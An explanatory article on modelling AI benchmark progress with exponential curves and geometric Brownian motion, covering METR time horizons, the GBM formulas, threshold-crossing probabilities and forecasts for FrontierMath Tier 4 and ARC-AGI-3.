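# Exponential and geometric Brownian motion models of AI benchmark scores

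## Benchmark trends and percentage-growth models

Exponential growth and geometric Brownian motion (GBM) are two mathematical models of a quantity that rises by a roughly steady percentage. The exponential model is a smooth curve. GBM, the standard model of stock prices in finance, adds random shocks that accumulate over time. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use exponential curves to extend the results of AI models on standard tests, or benchmarks. They measure how fast the best results have grown, assume that the percentage rate will hold, and calculate a future result or the date when a given result will be reached. GBM is not established practice in AI forecasting, but it is of interest because its accumulating shocks widen the range of plausible outcomes the further ahead one looks. A curve fitted to past data does not show this widening.

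### Benchmark scores and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. The benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The score is often the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, though some scores use other units, such as minutes.

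*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, treats a benchmark score as an observation that depends on the model, the benchmark version, the prompting or agent set-up, the computing budget for the run, the scoring procedure and the date. For example, a bigger computing budget can raise the score of an unchanged model. Before fitting a trend, forecasters therefore need some assurance that the scores came from comparable procedures and that any new version of the benchmark has a defensible link to the old one.

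Many models, including small and cheap ones, are not the best available when they are released. Forecasters therefore usually keep only the frontier series, which consists of the dated scores of models that set a new record at release. If five models appear in turn and score 20, 35, 30, 50 and 45, the frontier series is 20, 35, 50. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces this "running-maximum" score for major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses a slightly looser definition. When scores are plotted against release date, a model is on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher, so a model that only equals the record also counts.

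### What a forecaster wants from the series

Some forecasts predict a benchmark score at a given date. *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, concerned a test of general-purpose AI assistants. The community forecast was 65, and the answer was 65.12. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until the last day of 2024 and forecasters could follow the scores as they came in. The central estimate was 51.9%, with a range from 40.1% to 62.5%, for another Metaculus question about the best score before 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

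Other forecasts estimate when a series will reach a given value. The best-known examples concern the time horizon, a measure from the research non-profit METR. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, gives projected dates for horizons of a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40 hours), a workmonth (167 hours) and a workyear (2,000 hours).

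Both kinds of forecast need a precise target. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* lists three things a dated forecast adds to a score: the exact quantity to estimate, the axis along which progress is measured, and a rule for deciding when the series has crossed the threshold. For example, nobody can answer "When will AI do a month of work?" without specifying the tasks and the success rate.

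### Fixed amounts and fixed percentages

After choosing a target, the forecaster must decide what kind of growth to extend. The table shows two hypothetical scores that both start at 10. One gains 10 points a year, and the other grows by 100% a year, so it doubles annually.

| Year | Gains 10 points a year | Its logarithm (base 10) | Gains 100% a year | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
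| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.30 | 20 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.48 | 40 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.60 | 80 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.70 | 160 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.78 | 320 | 2.51 |

The scores are equal after one year and only 10 points apart after two, a gap that ordinary noise in a benchmark could hide. By the fifth year, one is more than five times the other. A short series can therefore fit both assumptions reasonably well even though their forecasts differ greatly.

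Logarithms make the difference between linear and exponential growth easier to see. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one raises 10 to get that number, and it turns multiplication into addition. Doubling a score adds 0.30 to its logarithm, whether the score goes from 10 to 20 or from 160 to 320. On a log scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, a score that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line, while one that gains 10 points a year forms a curve that flattens. Analysts therefore plot a suspected exponential on a log scale and check whether the points fall along a straight line. Log-linear regression formalizes this check by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the score against date.

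The slope of that line gives the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double or, in a model with random shocks, how long the median forecast takes to double. Formulas usually use the natural logarithm (ln), whose base is about 2.718. If the natural logarithm of the quantity rises on average by ν a year, called the log drift, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by ν, or about 0.693/ν years. A log drift of 1.19 gives a doubling time of 0.58 years, or about seven months.

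METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that time horizons doubled every seven months over the previous six years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, converts this to growth of about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, time horizons are about 230% longer at the end of a year than at the start. By comparison, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, implies growth of roughly 40% a year.

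METR's technical paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), uses such a rate to estimate when AI will reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. OpenAI's model o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A working month is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings, which would take about 4.8 years from o1's release at the paper's estimate of 218 days per doubling. The paper also includes a check on which inputs matter. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the forecast would need one more doubling and the date would slip by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years, because each of the eight doublings would take twice as long. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the latest model's measured capability. METR's later estimates of that rate are considerably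 faster, around ten times a year according to *METR Time Horizons*.

### From random walks to geometric Brownian motion

Real series deviate from their trend lines, and forecasts depend on what one assumes about the deviations. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random shock. If the shocks average zero, the best forecast at any distance is the latest value, but the uncertainty around it grows with each step. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025), which uses the random walk as a baseline for predicting brain recordings, shows that the variance of the forecast after *h* steps is *h* times the variance of one step. The typical error therefore grows with the square root of *h*. If a single step has a standard deviation of 5, the error has a standard deviation of 10 after four steps and 15 after nine.

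A random walk can also have drift, a constant added to the series at each step along with the shock. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives examples from energy prices with and without drift. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, which is compatible with a random walk without drift. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, so a random walk model of it needs drift.

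In a geometric random walk, shocks multiply the value instead of adding to it. The logarithm of the series follows a random walk with drift, so a shock of a given size changes small and large values by the same percentage. Geometric Brownian motion (GBM) is the continuous-time version. Its percentage changes have a constant average rate and constant variability, and its shocks accumulate.

The "Brownian motion" in the name is the jitter of small particles suspended in a fluid. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier applied a similar process to stock prices in his 1900 thesis. Varnerlab's *Brownian Motion Models of Equity Pricing*, a university course text, explains that shocks in the ordinary version are amounts of money, so enough bad ones in a row can take the price below zero. Geometric Brownian motion (GBM) avoids this because a positive price that changes only by percentages stays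 positive. This also makes it suitable for a time horizon, which cannot be negative. However, GBM can take a percentage score above its maximum of 100.

Technology forecasters arrived at a similar model from Moore's law, which they had traditionally fitted by regressing the logarithm of cost on time. Farmer and Lafond recast the law as a geometric random walk with drift and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies. Its forecasts were more accurate than the regression's on average, especially over short periods. Without noise, both models produce the same exponential curve. With noise, a deviation from the curve has no effect on later values in the regression model, but in the random walk it permanently shifts the level from which later growth starts.

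The doubling score in the table illustrates this. Suppose that a forecaster is confident of the trend line, which stands at 80 in year 3, and that a new AI model then scores 120. Under the regression model, the forecast for year 4 is still 160, because the excess was a one-off. Under the geometric random walk, it is 240, double the new score. The better forecast would be 160 if the AI model did well because of an easy batch of test tasks, and 240 if it did well because of a lasting improvement in training methods.

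### Who extrapolates AI progress by percentages

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the extrapolation of empirical trends as one of the main methods of AI forecasting, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. They also note that this is difficult in practice because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, when the best models score close to the maximum and have little room to improve.

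METR's time horizon has become the most prominent exponential trend in the field. A speaker in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, called its seven-month doubling time "very load bearing" in people's thinking about timelines. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They criticise how METR estimates the horizons but do not dispute the exponential rise. They note that the estimation does not use release dates, so the straight line on the log scale is not built into the method. They also treat the popular comparison with Moore's law cautiously, because a time horizon is a statistical estimate and cannot be counted directly as transistors can.

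Several academic papers use METR's horizons as data. *The Customer Is the Builder* uses the simplest version of the common method, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% and 80% horizons against release date and extending it until it crosses each target. It gets a range of dates by resampling the models 10,000 times and refitting the line. The resulting bands cover variation among the selected models but not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, so they are narrower than the full uncertainty. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, fit exponential curves to a range of AI indicators and project that models in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That multiple strictly applies to the length of task a model can complete, and capability in a wider sense may not grow in the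 same proportion.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares a model in which horizons grow in proportion to computing power with a baseline of simple extrapolation. Under OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, the model's date for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability is seven years later than the baseline date. The gap gives some idea of how much the baseline forecast depends on the assumption that the past percentage growth rate will continue.

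The research organisation Epoch AI relies more on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single estimated score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the scores of models that were the best at their release to forecast progress of 0.55 capability units a year, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This straight-line forecast adds a fixed amount each year on the index's own scale, rather than a fixed percentage. For scores with a ceiling of 100%, researchers often use curves that level off, such as the S-shaped ones in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

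No published forecast of an AI benchmark appears to name GBM as its model. Forecasters commonly use log-linear regression, and GBM is the counterpart in which random shocks accumulate. Economic models of AI use GBM for other purposes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when firms should adopt AI, includes an extension in which the "external AI frontier" follows GBM, with an illustrative growth rate of 0.025 and a discount rate of 0.10. The model requires the growth rate to be below the discount rate, and the value chosen is unrelated to the growth of more than 200% a year in METR's data. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies GBM to the economic value of artificial general intelligence in a model of two rivals racing to deploy it. Tan calls the process a "tractable representation" of technological uncertainty and says the paper's main results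 would hold under a different one, since the thresholds at which the rivals deploy depend on neither the growth rate nor the volatility.

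## How constant percentage growth becomes an exponential forecast

A model of steady percentage growth starts from a rule for how the quantity changes over a very short time. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, give the rule for GBM:

dS = μS dt + σS dW

S is the current value of the quantity, such as a time horizon in minutes, and dS is its change over a short interval dt, a small fraction of a year. The mean growth rate μ sets the expected change, and the volatility σ sets the size of the random change. The source of randomness is dW, the change in a standard Brownian motion W over the interval, which has a mean of zero and a variance of dt. Both terms on the right contain S, so the changes are proportional to the current value. If σ is zero, S grows exponentially at the rate μ.

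Suppose a time horizon starts at 60 minutes, its median forecast doubles every six months, and σ is 0.5. The log drift ν is then ln 2 divided by 0.5, or 1.386 a year, and μ is 1.511. On the first day, the expected gain is about 0.25 minutes, while the random change has a standard deviation of about 1.6 minutes. At a horizon of 600 minutes, both figures would be ten times as large. Daily changes are an idealisation, because new results arrive only with new AI models.

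Growth outweighs noise over long enough periods, though not on any one day, because growth in the logarithm accumulates in proportion to time, while the typical size of the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time. In the example, growth overtakes one standard deviation of noise after about seven weeks. For a hypothetical share index with a log drift of 0.05 and a volatility of 0.2, it would take 16 years. In *Predictability Analysis and Prediction of Discrete Weather and Financial Time-Series Data*, Kiefer, Furtel and colleagues (2024) used GBM to forecast the Bitcoin price by the minute, the S&P 500 share index by the day and the yen–dollar exchange rate by the week. The GBM forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the latest value would not change. The growth term can contribute far more when a series doubles every six months, provided that the growth continues.

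### From the equation to the logarithm

Solving the equation for ln S turns the rule for short intervals into a forecast. In ordinary calculus, a small change in ln S equals dS/S, so the logarithm would grow at the rate μ. Random shocks make it grow more slowly on average. If a score of 100 rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends at 99. The two percentage changes average zero, but the logarithm has fallen by about 0.01. A rise and a fall of size ε lower the logarithm by about ε² in total, or ε²/2 per step. In GBM, the average squared shock over a short interval is σ² dt, so the logarithm grows by μ − σ²/2 a year on average.

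Itô's lemma, a rule of calculus for random processes named after the Japanese mathematician Kiyosi Itô, makes this exact:

1. Expand the change in the logarithm to second order: d ln S = dS/S − ½(dS/S)².
2. Substitute dS/S = μ dt + σ dW. The squared term becomes μ² dt² + 2μσ dt dW + σ²(dW)².
3. Drop the parts containing dt² and dt dW, which become negligible as the interval shrinks, and replace (dW)² with dt.
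4. Collect the terms: d ln S = (μ − σ²/2) dt + σ dW.

The third step replaces (dW)² with dt, even though dW is random and dt is not. Lorig (2026), in *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes*, justifies this by adding up the squared changes of a Brownian motion over many short intervals. Over a year divided into *n* equal intervals, the sum has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/*n*. Its standard deviation is 0.14 with 100 intervals and 0.014 with 10,000, so the sum is almost constant when the intervals are short. For a smooth curve, the same sum shrinks to zero, which is why the second-order term disappears in ordinary calculus.

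The right-hand side of the last equation no longer contains S, so the changes simply add up. Starting from S₀, the value after τ years is:

ln S(τ) = ln S₀ + ντ + σW(τ), where ν = μ − σ²/2

S(τ) = S₀ e^(ντ + σW(τ))

In the example, σ²/2 is 0.125, so a log drift of 1.386 requires a mean growth rate of 1.511.

A common error is to enter the slope of a log-linear regression as μ in GBM software. The slope estimates ν, because the regression works on logarithms, so the software subtracts σ²/2 from a rate that needs no subtraction. In the example, this lowers the median forecast after two years from 960 minutes to 748. The rates are also continuously compounded, so a log drift of 1.386 means that the median quadruples each year, which is growth of 300%, not 139%.

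### Median, mean and range

Because W(τ) is normally distributed with mean zero and variance τ, ln S(τ) is also normally distributed, with mean ln S₀ + ντ and variance σ²τ. S(τ) therefore has a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values.

The median is S₀e^(ντ), in line with *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009), which gives the median growth factor of a GBM. The mean is S₀e^(μτ). Other quantiles come from the formula S₀e^(ντ + zσ√τ), where z is the matching point on the standard normal distribution, such as −1.282 for the 10% quantile and 1.282 for the 90% quantile. After two years, the example gives these values:

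| Probability of a lower value | z | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.645 | 300 |
| 10% | −1.282 | 388 |
| 25% | −0.674 | 596 |
| 50% (the median) | 0 | 960 |
| 75% | 0.674 | 1,547 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 2,376 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 3,072 |

The 80% prediction interval runs from 388 to 2,376 minutes. Its ends are the median divided and multiplied by about 2.5, so in minutes it extends much further above the median than below it.

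The same asymmetry raises the mean to about 1,233 minutes, 28% above the median. On the log scale, a result one standard deviation above the median is 987 minutes higher, while a result one standard deviation below is only 487 minutes lower. About 64% of outcomes fall below the mean, and this share rises with the forecast horizon.

With high volatility, the mean and the median can move in opposite directions. Peters and Klein simulated 10,000 paths with μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, which makes the log drift −0.05. The theoretical mean grows by about 5% a year while the typical path shrinks by about 5% a year, because a few very successful paths raise the mean. They also show that the average of any finite number of paths eventually falls below the theoretical mean, and its growth rate approaches that of the typical path. Estimating the mean by simulation over a long horizon therefore requires a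 great many paths, so the formula is safer.

We observe only one path of AI progress, so the median is usually the better central forecast. The outcome is as likely to be above it as below it. The mean is better when a cost or benefit is proportional to the outcome. For example, someone who will pay a fixed price for each minute of the eventual time horizon should budget for the mean of 1,233 minutes rather than the median of 960.

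The model also implies a range for the observed growth rate. Over two years, the average yearly change in the logarithm has a standard deviation of σ/√2, or about 0.35. The observed doubling time therefore has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 4.8 and 8.1 months when the true parameters correspond to six. All these ranges assume that the forecaster knows ν and σ. According to *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (Markov, 2025), uncertainty about the drift adds variance that grows with the square of the horizon, and a randomly changing drift adds variance that grows with the cube.

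### The chance of reaching a threshold

Many forecasts concern a threshold rather than a value. Suppose someone wants to know whether the time horizon in the example will reach 2,400 minutes, a 40-hour working week, within two years. Two probabilities are relevant, and they measure different things.

The simpler one is the probability that the value is above 2,400 minutes at the end of year 2. The threshold is 40 times the starting value, so the logarithm must rise by ln 40, or 3.689. Its expected rise is 2 × 1.386 = 2.773, which is 0.916 less than required. Dividing this shortfall by the standard deviation of 0.707 gives 1.296, and the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.296 is about 9.8%.

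This figure leaves out paths that cross 2,400 minutes during the two years but end below that threshold. Including them requires the distribution of the first-passage time, which is the time when a path first reaches the threshold.

For Brownian motion without drift, Lorig uses the reflection principle to derive the probability that a path has reached a given level. If a path reaches the level and finishes below it, flipping the part after the first contact gives an equally likely path that finishes the same distance above the level. Half the paths that reach the level therefore finish above it, so the probability of having reached it is exactly twice the probability of finishing above it.

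Upward drift breaks this symmetry, because a path that has reached the threshold is more likely to keep rising than to fall back. The two probabilities are then closer together. Adès, Dufour and colleagues (2020), in *A class of copulae associated with Brownian motion processes and their maxima*, give the distribution of the highest value that a Brownian motion with drift reaches in a given period. To apply it to GBM, one works with logarithms. *Last Hitting Time Distributions for Solvable Diffusions* (2025) uses the same conversion, in which a threshold K becomes the log distance ln(K/S₀), divided by σ if the Brownian motion is to have unit volatility. Writing b for ln(K/S₀), the probability of reaching a threshold K above S₀ by time τ is:

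P(reach K by τ) = Φ((ντ − b)/(σ√τ)) + e^(2νb/σ²) × Φ((−b − ντ)/(σ√τ))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term is the probability of finishing above the threshold, 9.75% before rounding. The second term adds the probability of reaching the threshold but finishing below it. In the example, this term is about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ multiplied by about 3.2 × 10⁻²⁰, which comes to 1.86%. The total is about 11.6%.

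A question about a record score, such as the Metaculus question on the best GAIA score before 2025, needs the first-passage probability, because a record still stands if later models do worse. The record is the running maximum of the path, and Lorig notes that this maximum is at or above a level exactly when the path has already hit that level. The simpler probability suits a question about the level on a particular date, such as whether the model a company offers on 31 December will have a time horizon above 2,400 minutes.

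The choice also affects the central forecast. The median forecast for the end of year 2 is 960 minutes, but the median forecast for the record by then is about 1,047 minutes. The probability of having reached 960 minutes by the end of year 2 is 55%, compared with 50% for being above it at that time.

The first-passage formula assumes continuous observation, but researchers can record a benchmark score only when there is a model to test. With a few releases, including one at the end of year 2, the probability of a record above 2,400 minutes is between 9.8% and 11.6%. The formula also requires parameters for an underlying level that can fall as well as rise, so estimates from a frontier series, which never falls, cannot be used in it directly.

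One can also turn the calculation around and forecast the date of the crossing. As *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) explains, the time at which a Brownian motion first meets a constant or straight-line boundary has an inverse Gaussian distribution. For GBM with a positive log drift, its density at time t is:

f(t) = b/(σ√(2πt³)) × e^(−(b − νt)²/(2σ²t))

The mean crossing time is b/ν, which is also when the exponential curve through the medians reaches the threshold. In the example, the mean is 2.66 years, the standard deviation is 0.59 years, and the median is 2.60 years. If the log drift stays the same, greater volatility makes the crossing time less certain but doesn't change its mean.

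These results depend on positive drift. Lorig shows that a Brownian motion without drift is certain to reach any given level eventually, but that the expected wait is infinite. With a negative log drift, the path may never reach it. The parameters in the Peters and Klein simulation described above imply a 71% chance that a path will double at some point, even though the typical path shrinks.

### Why the forecast is always exponential

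A GBM forecast has an exponential shape because of the model's equation, whatever the data look like. The median forecast is S₀e^(ντ), so it is multiplied by the same factor over every interval of a given length, and fitting the model sets that factor. The median grows exponentially if the log drift ν is positive, stays flat if it is zero, and declines exponentially if it is negative.

GBM holds the log drift constant, so its median cannot rise and then level off, which would require the drift to fall towards zero over time. For the same reason, the median's doubling time cannot keep shortening. Changing the volatility changes the width of the range around the median but not the shape of the median.

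Suppose a forecaster fits GBM to a score that rises from 20 to 40 to 60 over two years, a constant gain of 20 points a year. The logarithm rises by ln 3, or 1.099, so the estimated log drift is 0.549 a year. The median forecast for the next year is about 104, compared with 80 if the gain stays at 20 points. The fit gives a positive growth rate and a doubling time of 1.26 years, and neither figure shows that the growth was linear. The forecaster has to check the shape separately by comparing the fit with alternative curves.

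Individual GBM paths can still appear to stall or accelerate for a while. In the running example, the chance that the time horizon will be no higher than it is now is 8.3% after three months, 2.5% after six months, and only about 1 in 23,000 after two years. The two-year figure follows from assuming a constant positive drift and a moderate volatility. It isn't strong evidence that AI progress will continue, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the source of the growth will run out.

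Proportional growth is also a special case of a broader rule in which, ignoring random shocks, the yearly gain is proportional to S raised to some power. In GBM, that power is exactly 1. With a power of 0.9, S would still grow without limit, but each doubling would take longer than the last, while with a power of 1.1 each would be quicker. The three cases could be hard to tell apart over a short series, so the assumption that the power is 1 needs some support from outside the series.

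### Reasons for assuming proportional growth

One reason to expect percentage growth is that improvements may multiply. Suppose a better training method makes an AI model's time horizon 20% longer, and better software tools make it another 20% longer. The horizon grows by 44% in total if the gains multiply, compared with 40% if they add. After ten such improvements, it would be 6.2 times its original length if the gains multiply, compared with 3 times if they add.

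Multiplicative growth also helps explain the random part of the model. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If many small, roughly independent improvements arrive at a steady rate, the central limit theorem implies that the total change in the logarithm is approximately normal, as in a geometric random walk.

This argument is weaker than it seems, partly because improvements can overlap. If the training method and the tools both help the model recover from the same kind of mistake, using both may help little more than using either alone. Researchers may also find the easiest improvements first, so later ones are smaller or take longer to discover. In that case the gains could still multiply, but the percentage growth rate would fall. The improvements are also unlikely to be independent, because AI companies copy one another's methods and often use the same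 kinds of hardware.

Peters and Klein describe GBM as a useful model where relative fluctuations strongly affect how a system develops, and give stock prices and populations as examples. A population can grow in proportion to its size because twice as many animals can produce twice as many offspring. But a higher benchmark score does not by itself produce a larger gain in the next model. Some other process, such as AI models speeding up AI research, would have to link scores to later gains, with just the right strength to keep the percentage rate constant.

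The other main reason for an exponential forecast is that if the computing power used for training grows exponentially, it seems natural for capability to do the same. But exponential growth in computing power can produce either exponential or linear growth in the score, depending on how capability responds. Suppose that computing power quadruples every year. If the score is proportional to the square root of computing power, it doubles every year. If each quadrupling instead adds 10 points, the score gains 10 points a year. Starting from 10, these are the two series in the earlier table, which reached 320 and 60 after five years.

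More generally, an exponential input produces an exponential output if the output is proportional to a fixed power of the input. If computing power grows at a continuous rate g and the score is proportional to computing power raised to the power β, the log drift is βg. The forecaster then has to justify both β and g. The relationship between computing power and scores may weaken after holding for past models, and limits on spending, energy supply or chip production may slow the growth of computing power. Whitfill and colleagues modelled this kind of slowdown.

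Both arguments also depend on the units of the score. An AI model that becomes 20% more capable in some underlying sense won't necessarily score 20% higher on a benchmark, especially if its score is already close to a ceiling.

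## Which benchmark measures can grow by percentages

The same progress can look exponential in one unit and linear in another, so GBM suits some benchmark measures and not others. Besides being positive and having no upper limit, the quantity must have meaningful ratios. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like growth of 100%, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is growth of 36%, because the two scales set zero at different temperatures.

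The table applies these requirements to four measures of AI progress.

| Measure | Possible values | What the zero means | Does GBM suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 0 to 100% | No task solved | Only well below the ceiling |
| Logit of percent correct | Any number, including negative ones | A score of 50% | No, but it suits the odds from which the logit comes |
| METR's time horizon | Any positive length of time | A task that takes no time | Yes, within the range of the available tasks |
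| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Any number | Nothing, because the zero is a convention | No, but it suits an exponentiated version |

### Percent correct

A model that scores 60% cannot double its score, however much its abilities improve. Percentage growth also depends on where the scale starts. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25%, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out. A rise from 30% to 40% on such a test is growth of one third, but if the guessing score counts as zero, the same rise is from 6.7% to 20%, so the score triples. Epoch AI makes this correction before calculating the ECI. Where it knows how many questions are faulty, it also rescales scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%.

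Faulty questions can lower the highest achievable score on a benchmark well below 100%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added only 1.5. All models together had solved 57%. Epoch AI now puts the error rate of those tiers at 43%, which leaves 57% that a model could get right. Errors in the test may therefore largely explain the models' apparent limit.

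The designer's choice of tasks also affects the shape of the trend. If a benchmark has 25 tasks at each of four difficulty levels, and AI models master one more level each year, the yearly scores are 25, 50, 75 and 100, which is a straight line. If it instead has 10, 10, 20 and 40 tasks at those levels, plus 20 harder tasks, the same models score 10, 20, 40 and 80, which is an exponential.

### The logit and the odds

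The logit removes the ceiling by converting the score to odds. If p is the score as a fraction, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. Scores of 73%, 88% and 95% have logits of about 1, 2 and 3, so equal steps on the logit scale correspond to smaller and smaller gains in the score as it approaches 100%.

GBM can describe the odds, which are always positive and have no upper limit, but not the logit, which can be negative. If the logit follows a Brownian motion with drift, the odds follow GBM, and the median score traces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. Forecast ranges also stay within those bounds. For example, if the median forecast is odds of 15 to 1, or 94%, and the range runs from a third of those odds to three times them, the forecast range for the score is 83% to 98%.

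The logit line and the exponential agree while scores are low. If the odds grow at a continuous rate r, a score p grows at the rate r(1 − p). This is 95% of r at a score of 5%, half of r at 50%, and one tenth of r at 90%. Early results on a hard benchmark therefore cannot show which of the two curves the score will follow.

The transform also has weaknesses. Scores of 0 and 100% have no finite logit, and near either end a single task changes the logit a lot. On a test of 41 problems, going from 20 correct answers to 21 adds 0.10 to the logit, while going from 39 to 40 adds 0.72. The forecaster also has to know the highest achievable score, because 50% is halfway to the maximum on a test with no faulty questions but most of the way there if faulty questions limit the score to 60%.

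### Two scores that approached the ceiling

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 rose from very low to high within about a year. For each benchmark, one can draw an exponential curve and a logit line through two earlier scores and compare their forecasts with the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Data for the forecast | Earlier scores | Constant percentage growth | Logit line | GPT-6 Astra's score |
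|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems | 6.25%, then 39.6% | 91.5% | 65% | 97.6%, on corrected problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected problems | 19.5%, then about 75% | 178% | 94% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50%, then 30.16% | 121% | 66% | 62.7% |

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. The original set had 50 research-level problems, two of them public, and Epoch AI scored models on the other 48. On the day Tier 4 was announced, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest at 6.25%, or three problems, according to the Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. On 16 July 2025, Wolf (2025) gave the same result to one decimal place in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* and reported that most leading models scored zero.

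Scores then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a table of published scores, lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6% on 24 April 2026. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems. There is no sign that this inflated the scores, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved a smaller share of those problems (25%) than of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back (55%).

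The first row of the table extends the trend between 16 July 2025 and 24 April 2026 to 30 August 2026, when Epoch AI began its run of GPT-6 Astra. The exponential forecast of 91.5% is much closer to the outcome than the logit line's 65%, but the forecasts and the outcome refer to different sets of problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven on 12 June 2026, leaving 41 private ones. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the original set at 40%, so a perfect model would have scored only about 60% on it. The exponential forecast was therefore impossible on the problems that produced the data. With a ceiling of 60%, the logit line gives 87% of the attainable score rather than 65%.

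Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also reports that the token budget, the amount of text a model could process on each problem, increased tenfold in November 2025. Epoch AI reran only some recent models under the new limit, so part of the rise in the original series may reflect the larger budget.

The corrected set gives a fairer comparison. LLM Reference lists GPT-5 Pro (version dated 6 October 2025) at 19.5% on this set. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75%. If one dates that score to 24 April 2026, like the Pro version's, constant percentage growth would pass 100% in early June and reach 178% by 30 August. The logit line gives 94% for that date, or between 38 and 39 of the 41 problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40. About a month later, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%.

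ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI model can explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out how to solve them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a best score of 0.50% at the launch in late March 2026. The foundation later reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. An exponential curve through the first two scores passes 100% in late August and gives 121% for 3 September, while a straight line through their logits gives 66%.

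These forecasts depend heavily on a tiny starting score. Starting from the best score in the foundation's first version of the paper, 0.37%, raises the exponential forecast to 134% and the logit forecast to 68%. How the test is run matters even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, contrasts this with the 63% from the test's organisers. Both results came from the foundation's tests on the same day, but with different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the test. The foundation treats the 62.7% from its standard harness as comparable with earlier scores, while the harness behind the 99.9% used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. A forecaster who took 99.9% as the outcome would have thought the logit forecast far too low.

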